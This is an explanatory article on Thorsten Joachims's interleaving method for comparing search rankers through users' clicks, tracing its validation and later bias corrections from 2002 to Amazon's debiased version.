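# Thorsten Joachims and interleaving: evaluating systems by user preference

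## Reading clicks as comparisons: Joachims's work of 2002 and 2003

Interleaving compares two search engines using people's clicks. A program merges both engines' results for a query into one list, shows it to the user, and credits each click to one engine or to both. The engine with more clicks over many searches wins the comparison. The method works for any system that orders documents or products in answer to a query. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, published the first tested version in 2002 and 2003. Interleaving is a form of paired comparison, a test in which a person chooses between two alternatives instead of scoring each one. The votes people now use to rank language models are also paired comparisons.

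Joachims studied in Dortmund, worked with the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, and has taught at Cornell since 2001. He recounts this in SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*, which marked his 2020 Innovation Award from the main professional society for data mining. He is Cornell's Vice Provost for AI Strategy, according to the local news report *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026).

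### Relevance judgments and absolute metrics

Before interleaving, there were two usual ways to evaluate a search engine. One relies on relevance judgments, in which an expert reads a document and grades how well it answers a query. With enough grades, an evaluator can check how near the top a ranker places the good documents. The grades are expensive, and a new document collection or group of users may need a new set. The expert also has to guess what the person who typed the query wanted. Asking that person would be better, but users rarely answer.

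The other way is to use a system's logs to compute an absolute metric, which scores that system alone. Examples are the share of searches that end without a click and the average position of the results that people click. To compare two rankers, the operator runs an A/B test, which shows each ranker to a separate group of users, and then compares the groups' scores. These metrics rely on implicit feedback, which is evidence of what users want taken from what they do rather than from ratings they give on request. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect, and a busy search engine produces millions of examples, but it is hard to know what a click means.

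In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims argued that a click is not an absolute judgment. His evidence came from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, which he and two colleagues had run with three different rankers. People who looked at the results thought the rankers differed substantially in quality. Yet over roughly 1,400 queries, the average position of a click was almost the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04.

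Joachims's explanation was that users look only at the first few links, perhaps ten, and click the most promising. If the whole list is poor, they click the best of it, even though a far better document may sit unseen at rank 10,000. Clicks are also subject to position bias, the tendency to click results near the top regardless of quality, so a click reflects a document's rank as well as its quality.

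This seems right as an account of how people search, but the LASER figures support it less than they appear to. The margins of error (two standard errors) range from 0.92 to 1.33 positions, so the experiment could not have detected a difference of half a position. The near-equal averages are consistent with Joachims's explanation, but also with a shortage of data.

### From clicks to pairs

Joachims argued that a click can support a comparison between the clicked link and the links the user passed over. His example is a real results page for the query "support vector machine" (a type of learning algorithm), on which the user clicked links 1, 3 and 7. The clicks don't establish that those three pages are relevant. But a user who reads from the top must have seen link 2 before clicking link 3 and decided against it, so link 3 is probably more relevant than link 2. By the same reasoning, link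 7 is probably more relevant than links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The general rule is to treat each clicked link as preferred to every unclicked link above it. The example yields five pairs. The click on link 1 yields none because there was no link above it. The rule doesn't compare links 1, 3 and 7 with one another, and it gives no preferences involving links below link 7.

Ordinary learning algorithms of the time expected labels such as "relevant" and "not relevant", so Joachims built one that learns from pairs, the Ranking SVM. It describes each match between a query q and a document d by a list of numbers Φ(q, d), such as the overlap between the query and the page title, or whether Google has the page in its top ten. A weight vector w turns the list into a score, w · Φ(q, d), and the ranker sorts documents by score. For every pair in which the user preferred document i to document j, the training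 program imposes the constraint

w · Φ(q, i) ≥ w · Φ(q, j) + 1 − ξ

where ξ, which is never negative, measures how far the pair falls short. The program then picks the w that minimizes ½ w · w + C Σ ξ, with C setting how heavily violated pairs count against a simple solution. Satisfying the largest possible number of pairs exactly is computationally intractable in general. Penalizing the shortfalls instead gives a convex problem, which has no false optima for the program to get stuck in.

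The Ranking SVM is based on Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings. If the orderings agree on P pairs of documents and disagree on Q, then τ = (P − Q)/(P + Q). Two orderings of five documents that disagree on three of the ten pairs have a τ of 0.4. The Ranking SVM is trained to reduce the number of pairs on which the ranker and the user disagree, which raises τ and in effect moves the ranker's ordering toward the user's.

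Each pair puts a lower link above a higher one, so a ranker that reversed every list would satisfy all of them. For each clicked document, Joachims added artificial constraints placing it above 50 random others from the candidate set. He said these constraints stabilize the result and keep it fairly close to the original rankings. In a first trial on 112 of his own queries from October 2001, the learned ranker's error on held-out pairs fell to around 10%, well below that of Google or Microsoft's MSNSearch on the same pairs.

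### Do people read from the top?

The argument about links 2 and 3 holds only if the user looked at link 2. This was an assumption in 2002, and Joachims, Granka and colleagues later checked it with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005).

They gave Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. Five required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The first phase had 34 participants, with usable eye data for 29. The second had 22, with usable data for 16. In the second phase, the researchers showed one group Google's normal ranking, another group the ranking with the top two results swapped, and a third group the whole page of results in reverse order. No participant noticed the changes. Separate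 judges saw the result summaries in random order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

People did read roughly from top to bottom, though less thoroughly than Joachims assumed in 2002. Before clicking link 3, participants had looked at link 2 in 82.6% of cases and at link 1 in 73.9%. Before clicking link 6, they had looked at link 2 in only 54.5% of cases. Some of the gap arose because the eye tracker sometimes missed a look even at the link the participant clicked. Still, it is too strong to claim that users must have seen the links above the one they clicked, though they probably did.

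The study also separated two ways in which clicks mislead, one of which the researchers called trust bias. Participants looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google may have put the better page first, so the researchers used the judges' rankings to check. They looked at cases where a participant clicked only one of the top two results. On the normal page, the first result got 19 of 20 such clicks when it was the better one, while the second got 2 of 7 when it was better. Seven clicks is a small sample, but on the swapped page the first result also got most of the clicks, 10 of 17, when the second was better.

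Quality bias is the other. When the page as a whole got worse, people settled for worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average clicked result stood at 2.67 in the judges' ordering on the normal and swapped pages, and at 3.27 on the reversed page. This is the "best of a poor lot" behavior that Joachims had inferred from LASER, now with direct evidence behind it. (Absolute metrics are not blind, to be fair. Reversing the page moved the average clicked position from 2.66 to 4.03 and cut clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. Few engineers need help detecting a change that drastic.)

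In the first phase, preferences extracted by the 2002 rule matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time, which is a sensible ceiling for the rule. The rule's accuracy was 79.6% on the swapped page and 83.0% on the reversed one, and neither change was statistically significant. Joachims and colleagues also tried assuming that users preferred results they clicked later to those they clicked earlier, but that rule was right only 28.6% of the time on the reversed page.

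Clicks can therefore be read as comparisons despite biases that make them unreliable as absolute judgments of relevance. But these comparisons are between documents within one ranking, and someone choosing between two rankers needs to know which ranking is better.

### Four conditions for a fair test

Joachims (2003), in *Evaluating Retrieval Performance Using Clickthrough Data*, took up that problem. The account of the chapter given here comes from a later article, *Large-Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (2012), which Joachims wrote with Olivier Chapelle, Filip Radlinski and Yisong Yue. By that account he wanted a test that would meet four conditions:

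- It is blind: users cannot tell which ranker supplied which result.
- It resists biases in users' decisions that have nothing to do with the quality of the results.
- It barely changes the experience of searching.
- It produces clicks that reflect what users prefer.

Joachims rejected the obvious design, which is to show the two rankings side by side and see which gets more clicks. People don't expect two columns of results from a search engine, so they would no longer search as they normally do. The layout can also introduce a new bias, since someone in the habit of starting on the left will click more on the left, whichever ranking is there.

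Merging the rankings into one list avoids both problems. The information scientist Paul Kantor had sketched this idea in 1988 but never tested it. A merged list looks like any other results page, and if the titles and layout are uniform, users can't tell which ranking a link came from. Position bias remains, though. A link in the top slot will collect clicks just for being there, whichever ranker it came from, so the merging has to share the good positions evenly between the rankers.

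### Balanced interleaving

Joachims's method for doing this is now called balanced interleaving. It starts with two rankings for the same query, one from ranker A and one from ranker B.

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker has priority for this search.
2. Start at the top of both rankings. Take the next result from whichever ranking has supplied fewer so far, or from the one with priority if they are level.
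3. Add the result to the merged list, unless it is there already. Either way, count it as taken and move one place down that ranking.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Wherever a user stops reading the merged list, they have seen the top results of A and the top results of B, in numbers that differ by at most one. The coin toss decides which ranking gets the extra place, including the valuable first one, and over many searches this evens out.

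Scoring has to account for results that appear in both rankings, and it would be unfair to count results that the user never reached. So the method sets a cutoff, k. It takes the lowest result in the merged list that the user clicked and finds its position in A and in B. The smaller of those two numbers is k. The method then counts the clicks on results in the top k of A and does the same for B. A click on a result in both counts for both. The ranker with more clicks wins the search, and equal counts make a tie.

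The 2012 article gives a small example. Ranker A returns (a, b, c, d) and ranker B returns (b, e, a, f). If A has priority, the merged list begins a, b, e, c, and if B has priority, it begins b, a, e, c. Suppose the user clicks b and e. The lowest click is e, which is second in B and absent from A, so k = 2. A's top two results are a and b, of which the user clicked one. B's top two are b and e, and the user clicked both, so B wins 2 to 1.

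The 2002 paper gives an example with real pages, again for the query "support vector machine". The user clicked links 1, 3 and 7 of a merged list. Link 7 was fourth in ranking A and did not appear in the top eight of ranking B, so k = 4. The user had clicked three of A's top four links but only one of B's. One of the clicked pages, the site for Joachims's own SVM-Light software, was second in A but fifth in B, just too low to count for B. One search is weak evidence, and the method does not treat it as conclusive.

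The 2012 article combines the results of many searches into a preference score, which is the share of searches that ranker A wins, with ties counted as half, minus 0.5. If A wins 40% of searches, loses 30% and ties 30%, the score is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%. Zero means that users show no preference, and a negative score favors B. The size of a win doesn't matter, so a search that ends 2 to 1 counts as much as one that ends 5 to 0.

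Joachims inferred better results from more clicks by making two assumptions: users click a more relevant link at least slightly more often than a less relevant one, and nothing else about how the links appear affects which ones they click. He reported that a companion paper of 2002 had proved that, under these assumptions and with enough searches, the test gives the same result as manual relevance judgments, and had confirmed this by experiment. A user with no preference should click equally often on the top k results of each ranking, but researchers later found pairs of rankings for which balanced interleaving breaks this rule.

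### The first comparison with Google

In the second half of the 2002 paper, Joachims applied the method to Striver, a meta-search engine he had built. Striver had no index of its own. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, pooled the top 100 links from each, and ranked the pool itself. On October 31, 2001, he opened it to about 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at Dortmund and asked them to use it as they would any search engine. By November 20 they had produced 260 queries with at least one click, and he trained the Ranking SVM on those.

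From then until December 2, Striver interleaved the learned ranking with that of Google, MSNSearch or Toprank, chosen at random for each query. Toprank was a meta-search ranking that involved no learning. It listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

| Learned ranker against | Wins | Losses | Ties with clicks | No clicks | Searches | Preference score, all searches |
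|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 | 9.1% |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 | 17.5% |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 | 11.5% |

The counts are from the paper, and the scores in the last column are calculated from them with the later formula, counting a search without clicks as a tie. All three results were statistically significant at the 95% level, on a test of whether the wins and losses, leaving out ties, could plausibly have come from flipping a fair coin.

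The Toprank result is arguably the most informative of the three. The learned system might beat Google just because it pools results from five engines, but Toprank drew on the same five and still lost, which suggests that learning helped. This is also the statistically weakest of the three results, since 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 9 about 4% of the time. The test also assumes that the 180 searches were independent, but about 20 people from one laboratory made all of them, many presumably on related subjects.

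Joachims claimed only that the learned ranker was better for this group of users, and the learned weights suggest that the improvement was local. They raised the ranking of pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, and of pages with German addresses. This was sensible for computer scientists in Dortmund but might be bad for almost anybody else. The result is still encouraging for the evaluation method, because about 180 ordinary searches were enough to detect that a particular group preferred a ranking fitted to it, without anyone having to grade documents.

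A harder worry is that the ranker may have learned from clicks to put attractive titles first, and a test that counts clicks would reward it for that even if the pages were no better. Striver showed only the title and address of each page, so users had nothing else to go on when they clicked. The learned ranker gave its largest weight, 0.60, to the match between the query and the words of the title. The eye-tracking study gives some idea of how much this matters. In its second phase, preferences extracted from clicks agreed with judges 83.1% of the time when the judges saw only the result summaries, and 78.2% when they read the pages. The difference was not statistically significant, and Joachims and colleagues put the typical drop across their extraction rules at around three percentage points.

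## The tests of 2008 to 2012: does interleaving find the better ranker?

Balanced interleaving can pick a winner even when users have no preference. Suppose ranker A returns (a, b, c, d), ranker B returns (b, c, d, a), and a user clicks one result at random. The cutoff k is then the clicked result's better position in the two rankings, so the ranker that places it higher wins, which is B for every result except a.

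| Clicked result | Position in A | Position in B | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 1 | A |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| c | 3 | 2 | 2 | B |
| d | 4 | 3 | 3 | B |

B wins three times in four, which gives a preference score of −25% when the correct score is zero. The rankers agree on the order of b, c and d, but B places each of them one position higher, which is enough to win the search. The coin toss that decides which ranker goes first doesn't correct this, because the scoring depends only on positions in the two original rankings. The same pattern arises when an engineer moves one result from the bottom to the top and leaves the rest in order, and the test is then biased against the change.

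### Team-draft interleaving

Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims introduced a second method in 2008 that avoids the problem. They called it team-draft interleaving, after the way two captains pick teams for a friendly game. It works like this:

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker picks first in this round.
2. Add that ranker's highest result that is not yet in the merged list, and record it as belonging to that ranker's team.
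3. Do the same for the other ranker.
4. Start a new round, with a new coin toss, until the list is long enough.

The scoring is simpler than before. Each clicked result counts for its team, and the team with more clicked results wins the search.

In the example above, the first round always puts a on A's team and b on B's team, whichever ranker picks first. Both rankers put c ahead of d, so the ranker that wins the second toss gets c and the other gets d. Each team ends up with two of the four results, and a random click is equally likely to count for either team.

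The same holds for any pair of rankings. Every slot in the merged list has an even chance of belonging to A or to B, so a user who clicks by position alone gives both teams the same number of clicks on average. But Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *Taking the Counterfactual Online* that the method is not free of every bias.

### Three search engines

Neither method is much use unless it picks the better ranker, and checking that requires rankers whose relative quality is already known some other way. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) brought together tests on three search engines.

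The oldest data, which first appeared in the 2008 study, came from the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims made the site's ranker worse on purpose, so they knew in advance which rankers were better. In one series they removed the special treatment of fields such as the title, and then also shuffled the top results. In the other they swapped two, and then four, of the top five results with results from further down. Each series had three rankers, including the original, which gave three pairs to compare. Each condition received about 3,400 to 4,900 searches.

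*Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) first reported the Bing data. The rankers came from normal development, and nobody had damaged them. Three of the five comparisons were between major revisions, called A, B and C. The other two tested small changes, D to the handling of rare queries and E to some parameters. Each comparison ran on a small fraction of Bing's users, from Tuesday to Friday, until it had collected 190,000 to 220,000 searches with clicks. The researchers adapted team-draft interleaving for the web by skipping any result that nearly duplicated one already in the list.

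The 2012 article added data from a second major commercial search engine.

### Agreement with known answers and with experts

On arXiv.org, both interleaving methods identified the better ranker in all six pairs. The results were statistically significant for all six pairs with balanced interleaving and for four with team-draft. The 2008 study also tested eight absolute metrics on the same site, including the number of clicks and the share of searches that users abandoned. None reliably reflected the quality of the rankers at that sample size.

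It is a little surprising that balanced interleaving, the flawed method, got more significant results than its replacement, team-draft interleaving. One likely reason is that team-draft interleaving adds noise when the rankers agree. If both rankers put the same page first and the user clicks only that page, balanced interleaving records a tie, while team-draft interleaving gives the win to whichever ranker won the coin toss. That is fair on average, but a few thousand searches may not be enough to average out the noise.

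The arXiv.org test has a known answer, but it is an easy one. Most engineers don't need to be told that shuffling the top results is a bad idea. The Bing comparisons tested realistic changes, for which the best available yardstick was expert relevance judgments. Trained judges had graded the top ten results of each ranker on a five-point scale for about 12,000 queries. Radlinski and Craswell turned the grades into several scores, the most important being NDCG@5. It adds up the quality of the top five results, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the best total possible for that query. In symbols, a result with grade r at position j contributes

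(2^r − 1) / log(j + 1)

so a fifth result counts about 39% as much as an equally good first one.

| Bing comparison | NDCG@5 difference (points out of 100) | User preference by interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 1.41 | 1.4% |
| C over B | 0.83 | 1.2% |
| B over A | 0.58 | 0.9% |
| D, rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| E, parameter change | 0.01 | −0.4% |

A positive number favors the ranker that Bing's developers expected to be better. The preferences leave out tied searches, so 1.4% means that C won 51.4% of the rest. The margins are all small, but they mostly rise and fall with the experts' scores, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement in size and direction, and 0 is none). Two cruder expert scores, which treat each result as either relevant or not, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.66 with interleaving.

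These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation of 0.88 rests on five points, and its p-value of 0.048 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The points are also not independent, because the average NDCG difference between C and A must equal the difference between C and B plus the difference between B and A (0.83 + 0.58 = 1.41). Without the comparison of C with A, the correlation for the other four pairs is still about 0.91, calculated from the rounded figures in the table. But four unrelated points would show a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time.

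Comparison E shows the difficulty of using expert judgments as the standard. NDCG@5 was practically the same for both rankers. The two cruder scores were higher for the new ranker, though the difference in one of them, MAP, wasn't significant in any sample, even with 10,000 queries. Users preferred the old ranker, and their preference was statistically significant. They may have noticed something the judges missed, or they may have clicked for reasons other than quality, and there is no third source that could settle which.

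The tests are good evidence that interleaving is accurate when the better ranker was already known, but only suggestive evidence when it wasn't. The case is stronger because the most worrying errors, such as users consistently favoring the worse of two very different rankers, did not appear on arXiv.org or Bing.

### How much data each method needs

The evidence on sensitivity is much stronger. Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, cite the 2008 study and the 2012 article for the claim that interleaving is 10 to 100 times as efficient as A/B testing, so 10,000 to 100,000 interleaved searches could replace an A/B test that needs a million. Later results from industry are in the same range. Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, found a 60-fold gain over A/B tests in ten experiments,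 and *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a gain of about 50-fold.

To compare clicks with expert judgments, Radlinski and Craswell drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes from the Bing data and counted how often a sample gave the same winner as the full data. Averaged over the five comparisons, interleaving did so 70.2% of the time with 1,000 searches, 91.3% with 10,000 and 98.8% with 50,000. For the major revisions, they considered 50,000 clicked searches about as reliable as 5,000 expert-judged queries, or ten clicked searches per judged query. For the two small changes, matching the reliability of 50,000 clicked searches took more than 10,000 judged queries.

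Replacing one judged query with ten clicked searches is worthwhile for a company with millions of users, but less obviously so for a small site. Radlinski and Craswell thought that tens to hundreds of regular users would be enough for an academic experiment. A hundred users would each have to make 500 searches with clicks, which would take 50 days at ten a day. This is possible, but slow if there are many rankers to test.

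Academic test collections often contain 50 to 200 queries. With samples of that size, NDCG@5 computed from expert judgments picked the better Bing ranker between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the pair. On change D, MAP tended to pick the wrong ranker in small samples and the right one in large ones. The change helped a few rare queries a great deal and slightly hurt many common ones, and small samples mostly missed the rare queries.

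Reliability here means consistency, though, and a test that always picked the worse ranker would also be consistent. The sampling experiments measure how quickly interleaving settles on a ranker. To judge whether that ranker is the better one, we have to rely on the more limited evidence from arXiv.org and the experts.

### Why merging the lists saves data

Part of the explanation applies to any paired test. An A/B test tries each ranker on different people, who type different queries. Some want a particular website and click once, while others are researching a subject and click on many results. These differences have nothing to do with the rankers, but they add variation to the averages, so the test needs many searches to compensate. Interleaving compares both rankers on the same person and query, so much of this variation cancels out.

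Iizuka and colleagues identified another reason interleaving can be more efficient than A/B testing. In their model, users click a result if they look at it and it is relevant. The two methods make errors equally often if the chance of looking does not depend on how good the results are. Interleaving makes fewer errors when users leave after finding something good, because a click for the better ranker then makes a click for the worse one less likely.

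One of their numerical settings shows how large this effect can be. They set the chance of looking to 1/(100x + 1), where x is the relevance of the better results shown, so people stop looking sooner when the results are good. Ranker A has a relevance of 1.0 and ranker B has 0.2. In an A/B test, A's click rate is proportional to 1.0 × 1/101, or 0.0099. B's users keep looking for longer, so B's rate is 0.2 × 1/21, or 0.0095. The rates are almost equal, although A's relevance is five times B's. In a merged list, users also see A's results, so they look less at B's, and B's rate falls to 0.2 × 1/101, or 0.0020. The gap between the rankers is then about 21 times as large as in the A/B test.

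This is close to what Joachims suspected in 2002, when he saw that people given a poor list click the best results in it. A/B tests are weak in this case because the worse ranker's users work harder to make up for its failings. The setting is extreme, and interleaving's advantage is small when users leave at a lower rate. In simulations with users who click every relevant result and never leave early, Iizuka and colleagues found little or no difference between the methods.

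Early exits may not be the only explanation. The proof adds the variance of A's clicks to the variance of B's as if the two were unrelated, which leaves out the cancelling described above. The simulated users follow fixed rules, so they differ from one another much less than real people do. The analysis also covers a simplified method that tosses a coin for every slot, and it assumes that the rankers have no results in common, although real rankers usually share many.

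### Getting more out of each click

The easiest way to reduce the data needed even further is to change how interleaving treats clicks on shared results. For the query "facebook", 96% of the searches with a click in the comparison of A with C ended in a click on Facebook's home page, which both rankers put first. Team-draft interleaving credits that click to one ranker by coin toss, so it doesn't show which ranker is better. Radlinski and Craswell therefore tried ignoring clicks on any results at the top that both rankers listed in the same order.

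On average this does not change which ranker wins, but it makes the differences much easier to detect. In the comparison of A with C, 40.3% of searches had a click that still counted, and among those C's advantage was 3.5% instead of 1.4%. For change D, only 7.1% of searches counted, as makes sense for a change to rare queries, and the advantage rose from 0.6% to 6.9%. By the usual sampling arithmetic, removing searches whose outcome is random reduces the number needed in proportion to the share that remains. That would be a 14-fold reduction for D and about 2.5-fold for the major revisions.

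The remaining clicks can also show what users liked. The query "shaun cassidy ruby and the rockits", about an actor and his television series, produced 27 searches with a winner. In 19 of them, a click on Shaun Cassidy's Wikipedia page decided the result, each time in favor of ranker C. Engineers can learn from such details, which they wouldn't see in a single overall score.

Interleaving can also give some clicks more weight than others. People click the top result partly out of habit, so a click further down may be better evidence of a real choice. When Radlinski and Craswell made a click's weight grow with the logarithm of its rank, samples of 5,000 searches gave the right overall winner 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Giving more weight to clicks near the top lowered the figure to 82.2%.

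Chapelle and colleagues went further and learned the weights from data. The program describes each click by a list of features, such as whether it was the user's last click, and gives each feature a weight. It then looks at past comparisons in which the better ranker is known. For each search it computes the margin, which is the weighted credit for the better ranker minus the credit for the other, and it chooses the weights that make

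average margin / standard deviation of the margin

as large as possible. The number of searches a test needs falls with the square of this ratio, so raising it by 20% would save about 30% of the data. The learned weights made interleaving more sensitive than counting all clicks equally. There is a risk in this, since the program looks for whatever separates the rankers it has seen, and a kind of click that separates those may mean little for the next pair. It also needs pairs for which somebody already knows the answer.

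### Comparing more than two rankers

A paired test directly compares only the two rankers in it. Ten rankers form 45 pairs, so testing every pair at 50,000 searches each would take 2.25 million searches. Interleaving each ranker with one common baseline would take fewer, but this only works if preferences are transitive, meaning that if users prefer C to B and B to A, they also prefer C to A.

Radlinski and Craswell found their results consistent with transitivity, as the 2008 study had. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly weak because Bing's major revisions gave them only one set of three rankers to check. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and only two are circular, so even random results would look transitive three times in four.

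The Bing figures also suggest that pairwise comparisons predict the order of other rankers better than the margins between them. Users preferred C to B by 1.2% and B to A by 0.9%, which add up to 2.1%, but they preferred C to A by only 1.4% when the two were compared directly. Comparisons against a shared baseline could therefore put rankers in the right order but give a poor estimate of how far apart they are.

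## Bias, corrections and industrial use since 2012

In their 2012 article, Chapelle and colleagues acknowledged several ways clicks can mislead an interleaved test. A ranker can win by returning poor pages with attractive summaries, a concern that already applied to Striver. Users who find the answer in a summary may not click, in which case the ranker that found it gets no credit. Part of a ranking's value also comes from the list as a whole. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car, so a good ranker returns both, but a click counts only toward a single document, not toward the mix.

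The article includes a counterexample in which team-draft interleaving, where rankers take turns picking results, favors the less useful list. Among users who issue a certain query, 49% want document a, 49% want b and 2% want c. Ranker A returns (a, b), which serves 98% of users, and ranker B returns (b, c), which serves 51%. Whichever ranker picks first, A contributes a and B contributes b. A then has nothing left to add, so B also contributes c. B therefore wins whenever the user wants b or c, which is 51% of comparisons, and A wins the rest.

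Interleaving records which ranker did better on each search, but not by how much. B wins the count of votes because 51% of users find what they want higher in its list. However, the users who want b would have found it only one place lower in A's list, while those who want a would not have found it in B's list at all.

Chapelle and colleagues replied that such errors may cancel out over many queries. That is plausible if the two rankers differ in unrelated ways, so that each benefits about equally often. It is much less plausible if one ranker diversifies its results by design, because the error can then count against that ranker on every ambiguous query, and collecting more searches would only make the wrong result look more certain.

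### Probabilistic and optimized interleaving

Team-draft interleaving can also fail to detect the better ranker in a simpler case. Suppose ranker A returns (a, b, c), ranker B returns (b, c, a), and only c is relevant. B is better because it puts c second instead of third. But a always goes to A's team and b to B's, and a coin toss decides which team gets c, so the expected result is a tie however long the test runs.

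Katja Hofmann, Shimon Whiteson and Maarten de Rijke proposed a requirement called fidelity, under which a ranking should win on average if it contains every relevant document that the other ranking does and places each of them higher. Their method, probabilistic interleaving, gives every document some chance of appearing at every position. For each position, the method picks a ranker by coin toss and draws a document at random from its ranking, with probability proportional to 1/r^τ for the document at rank r. With τ = 4 and three documents, the top-ranked document has a 93% chance of being drawn, the second 6% and the third 1%.

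When a user clicks a document, the method divides the credit between the rankers according to how likely each was to have supplied it, regardless of which one did. In the example, B gets about 74% of the credit for clicks on c and A gets 26%, so B wins. (These shares are calculated from probabilities in the appendix to *Taking the Counterfactual Online*, assuming users click c equally often wherever it appears.) The drawback is that users sometimes see an order that neither ranker would have chosen. In this example, c comes first in about 3.5% of searches.

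Radlinski and Craswell, in *Optimized Interleaving for Online Retrieval Evaluation* (2013), avoided this by treating the choice of lists as an optimization problem. Their method keeps any order the rankers agree on. In the example, both rankers put b above c, which leaves three possible lists: (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (b, c, a). Each document carries a credit, which can be its rank in B minus its rank in A. Document a then gets two points, while b and c get minus one each. A positive total favors A.

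The program looks for a set of probabilities under which random clicking favors neither ranker. Showing each list a third of the time works here, because the average credit at every position is then (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. A user who wants only c always gives a point to B, as fidelity requires.

Both methods come with two guarantees. If all documents are equally relevant, neither ranker wins on average. If each document is either relevant or irrelevant, and one ranker places every relevant document at least as high as the other does, the methods don't favor the worse ranker. Most real comparisons fall outside these cases, since each ranker usually places some relevant documents higher than the other does.

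### The proof of 2020

Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke defined bias more strictly in *Taking the Counterfactual Online*. They called a method unbiased only if its average result equals the true difference between two rankers' click rates, where a ranker's click rate is the number of clicks it would get per search if users saw only its list. They proved that team-draft, probabilistic and optimized interleaving can all wrongly pick the ranker with the lower click rate.

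Their proof uses the same two rankings, (a, b, c) and (b, c, a). The chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at a position multiplied by the document's appeal, which is the chance of a click once the user has looked. The numbers are illustrative. Users look at the three positions with chances of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the appeal is 0.1 for a, zero for b and 1.0 for c. Shown alone, the rankers would collect

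A: 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.90 clicks per search

B: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98 clicks per search

so B is better. In a team-draft test, however, A wins 41.9% of searches, B wins 36.2%, and the rest are ties. The coin toss gives c to either team equally often, so clicks on c favor neither ranker, and B gets no reward for placing it higher. The occasional click on a always counts for A. A little interest in a weak document is therefore enough to turn the earlier tie into a win for the wrong ranker.

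Probabilistic interleaving can fail by more. With other values, B would collect 1.05 clicks per search to A's 0.80, and A still wins. (For optimized interleaving, the values printed in the paper don't quite produce an error, but lowering the appeal of a from 0.5 to 0.4 does.)

To see how often this might matter, Oosterhuis and de Rijke simulated 1,000 comparisons between 2,000 rankers, using search datasets from Yahoo and Microsoft. Each interleaving method chose the wrong ranker in at least 2.2% of pairs, and increasing the number of queries per pair from 100,000 to 3 million corrected none of these errors. Most of them occurred where the click rates differed by less than 1%, but search companies generally consider a 1% gain worth having. The earlier tests were too small to detect an error rate of this size. If each of the 11 comparisons on arXiv.org and Bing had a 2.2% chance of going wrong,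 there would be a 78% chance of all 11 coming out right.

The 2.2% figure depends on one model of how users click, and the researchers warned against applying it elsewhere. They also proposed an alternative, LogOpt, based on a method for evaluating rankings that Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel published in 2017. LogOpt estimates how likely users are to look at each position and divides each click by the chance that the user saw the result, so a click on a rarely seen result counts for more. It also chooses which lists to show so that its result settles quickly. In the simulations, LogOpt's error kept falling after interleaving's had leveled off.

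The simulation is good evidence of bias, but probably not a fair test of how much data interleaving saves. Its simulated users decide where to look by position alone, and Iizuka and colleagues found that interleaving had no advantage over an A/B test under that condition.

### Amazon's correction

Bi and colleagues at Amazon found that balanced interleaving, Joachims's original method, had a bias that did not cancel out in real searches. They wanted to keep the method because it takes little computation to run. Amazon answers almost a third of its search traffic from stored results, and balanced interleaving needs only two stored lists per query, one for each outcome of the coin toss. With team-draft interleaving, the number of possible lists can double at every toss. Probabilistic interleaving can produce any order, so ten products have about 3.6 million possible lists.

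In their version, only the ranker that placed a product higher gets credit for it. Suppose A returns (a, b, c, d) and B returns (a, x, b, c). B gets credit for x, A gets credit for b, c and d, and neither gets credit for a. A shopper who clicks at random will, on average, give A three times as much credit as B. The correction divides each ranker's credit by its share of the products that can earn credit, which is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. With one click on each product, A gets 3 ÷ (3/4) = 4 and B gets 1 ÷ (1/4) = 4, so they tie.

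The team tested the correction on ten pairs of rankers that Amazon had already compared in A/B tests. The differences between rankers included new ways of handling high-quality brands and fast shipping. Each interleaving experiment covered between 2.6 million and 54.2 million shopping sessions over two to four weeks, and the team compared the rankers by revenue. Without the correction, interleaving disagreed with the A/B test about the winner in three of the ten experiments. With it, the two agreed in all ten, and the correlation between their results rose from 0.53 to 0.89. The correction did not reduce interleaving's sensitivity.

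The three failures also had the most uneven splits of opportunities to earn credit, with one ranker getting 36%, 45% and 47% of them. When a ranker promotes certain products, balanced interleaving's bias against such changes recurs across queries, so the errors don't cancel out.

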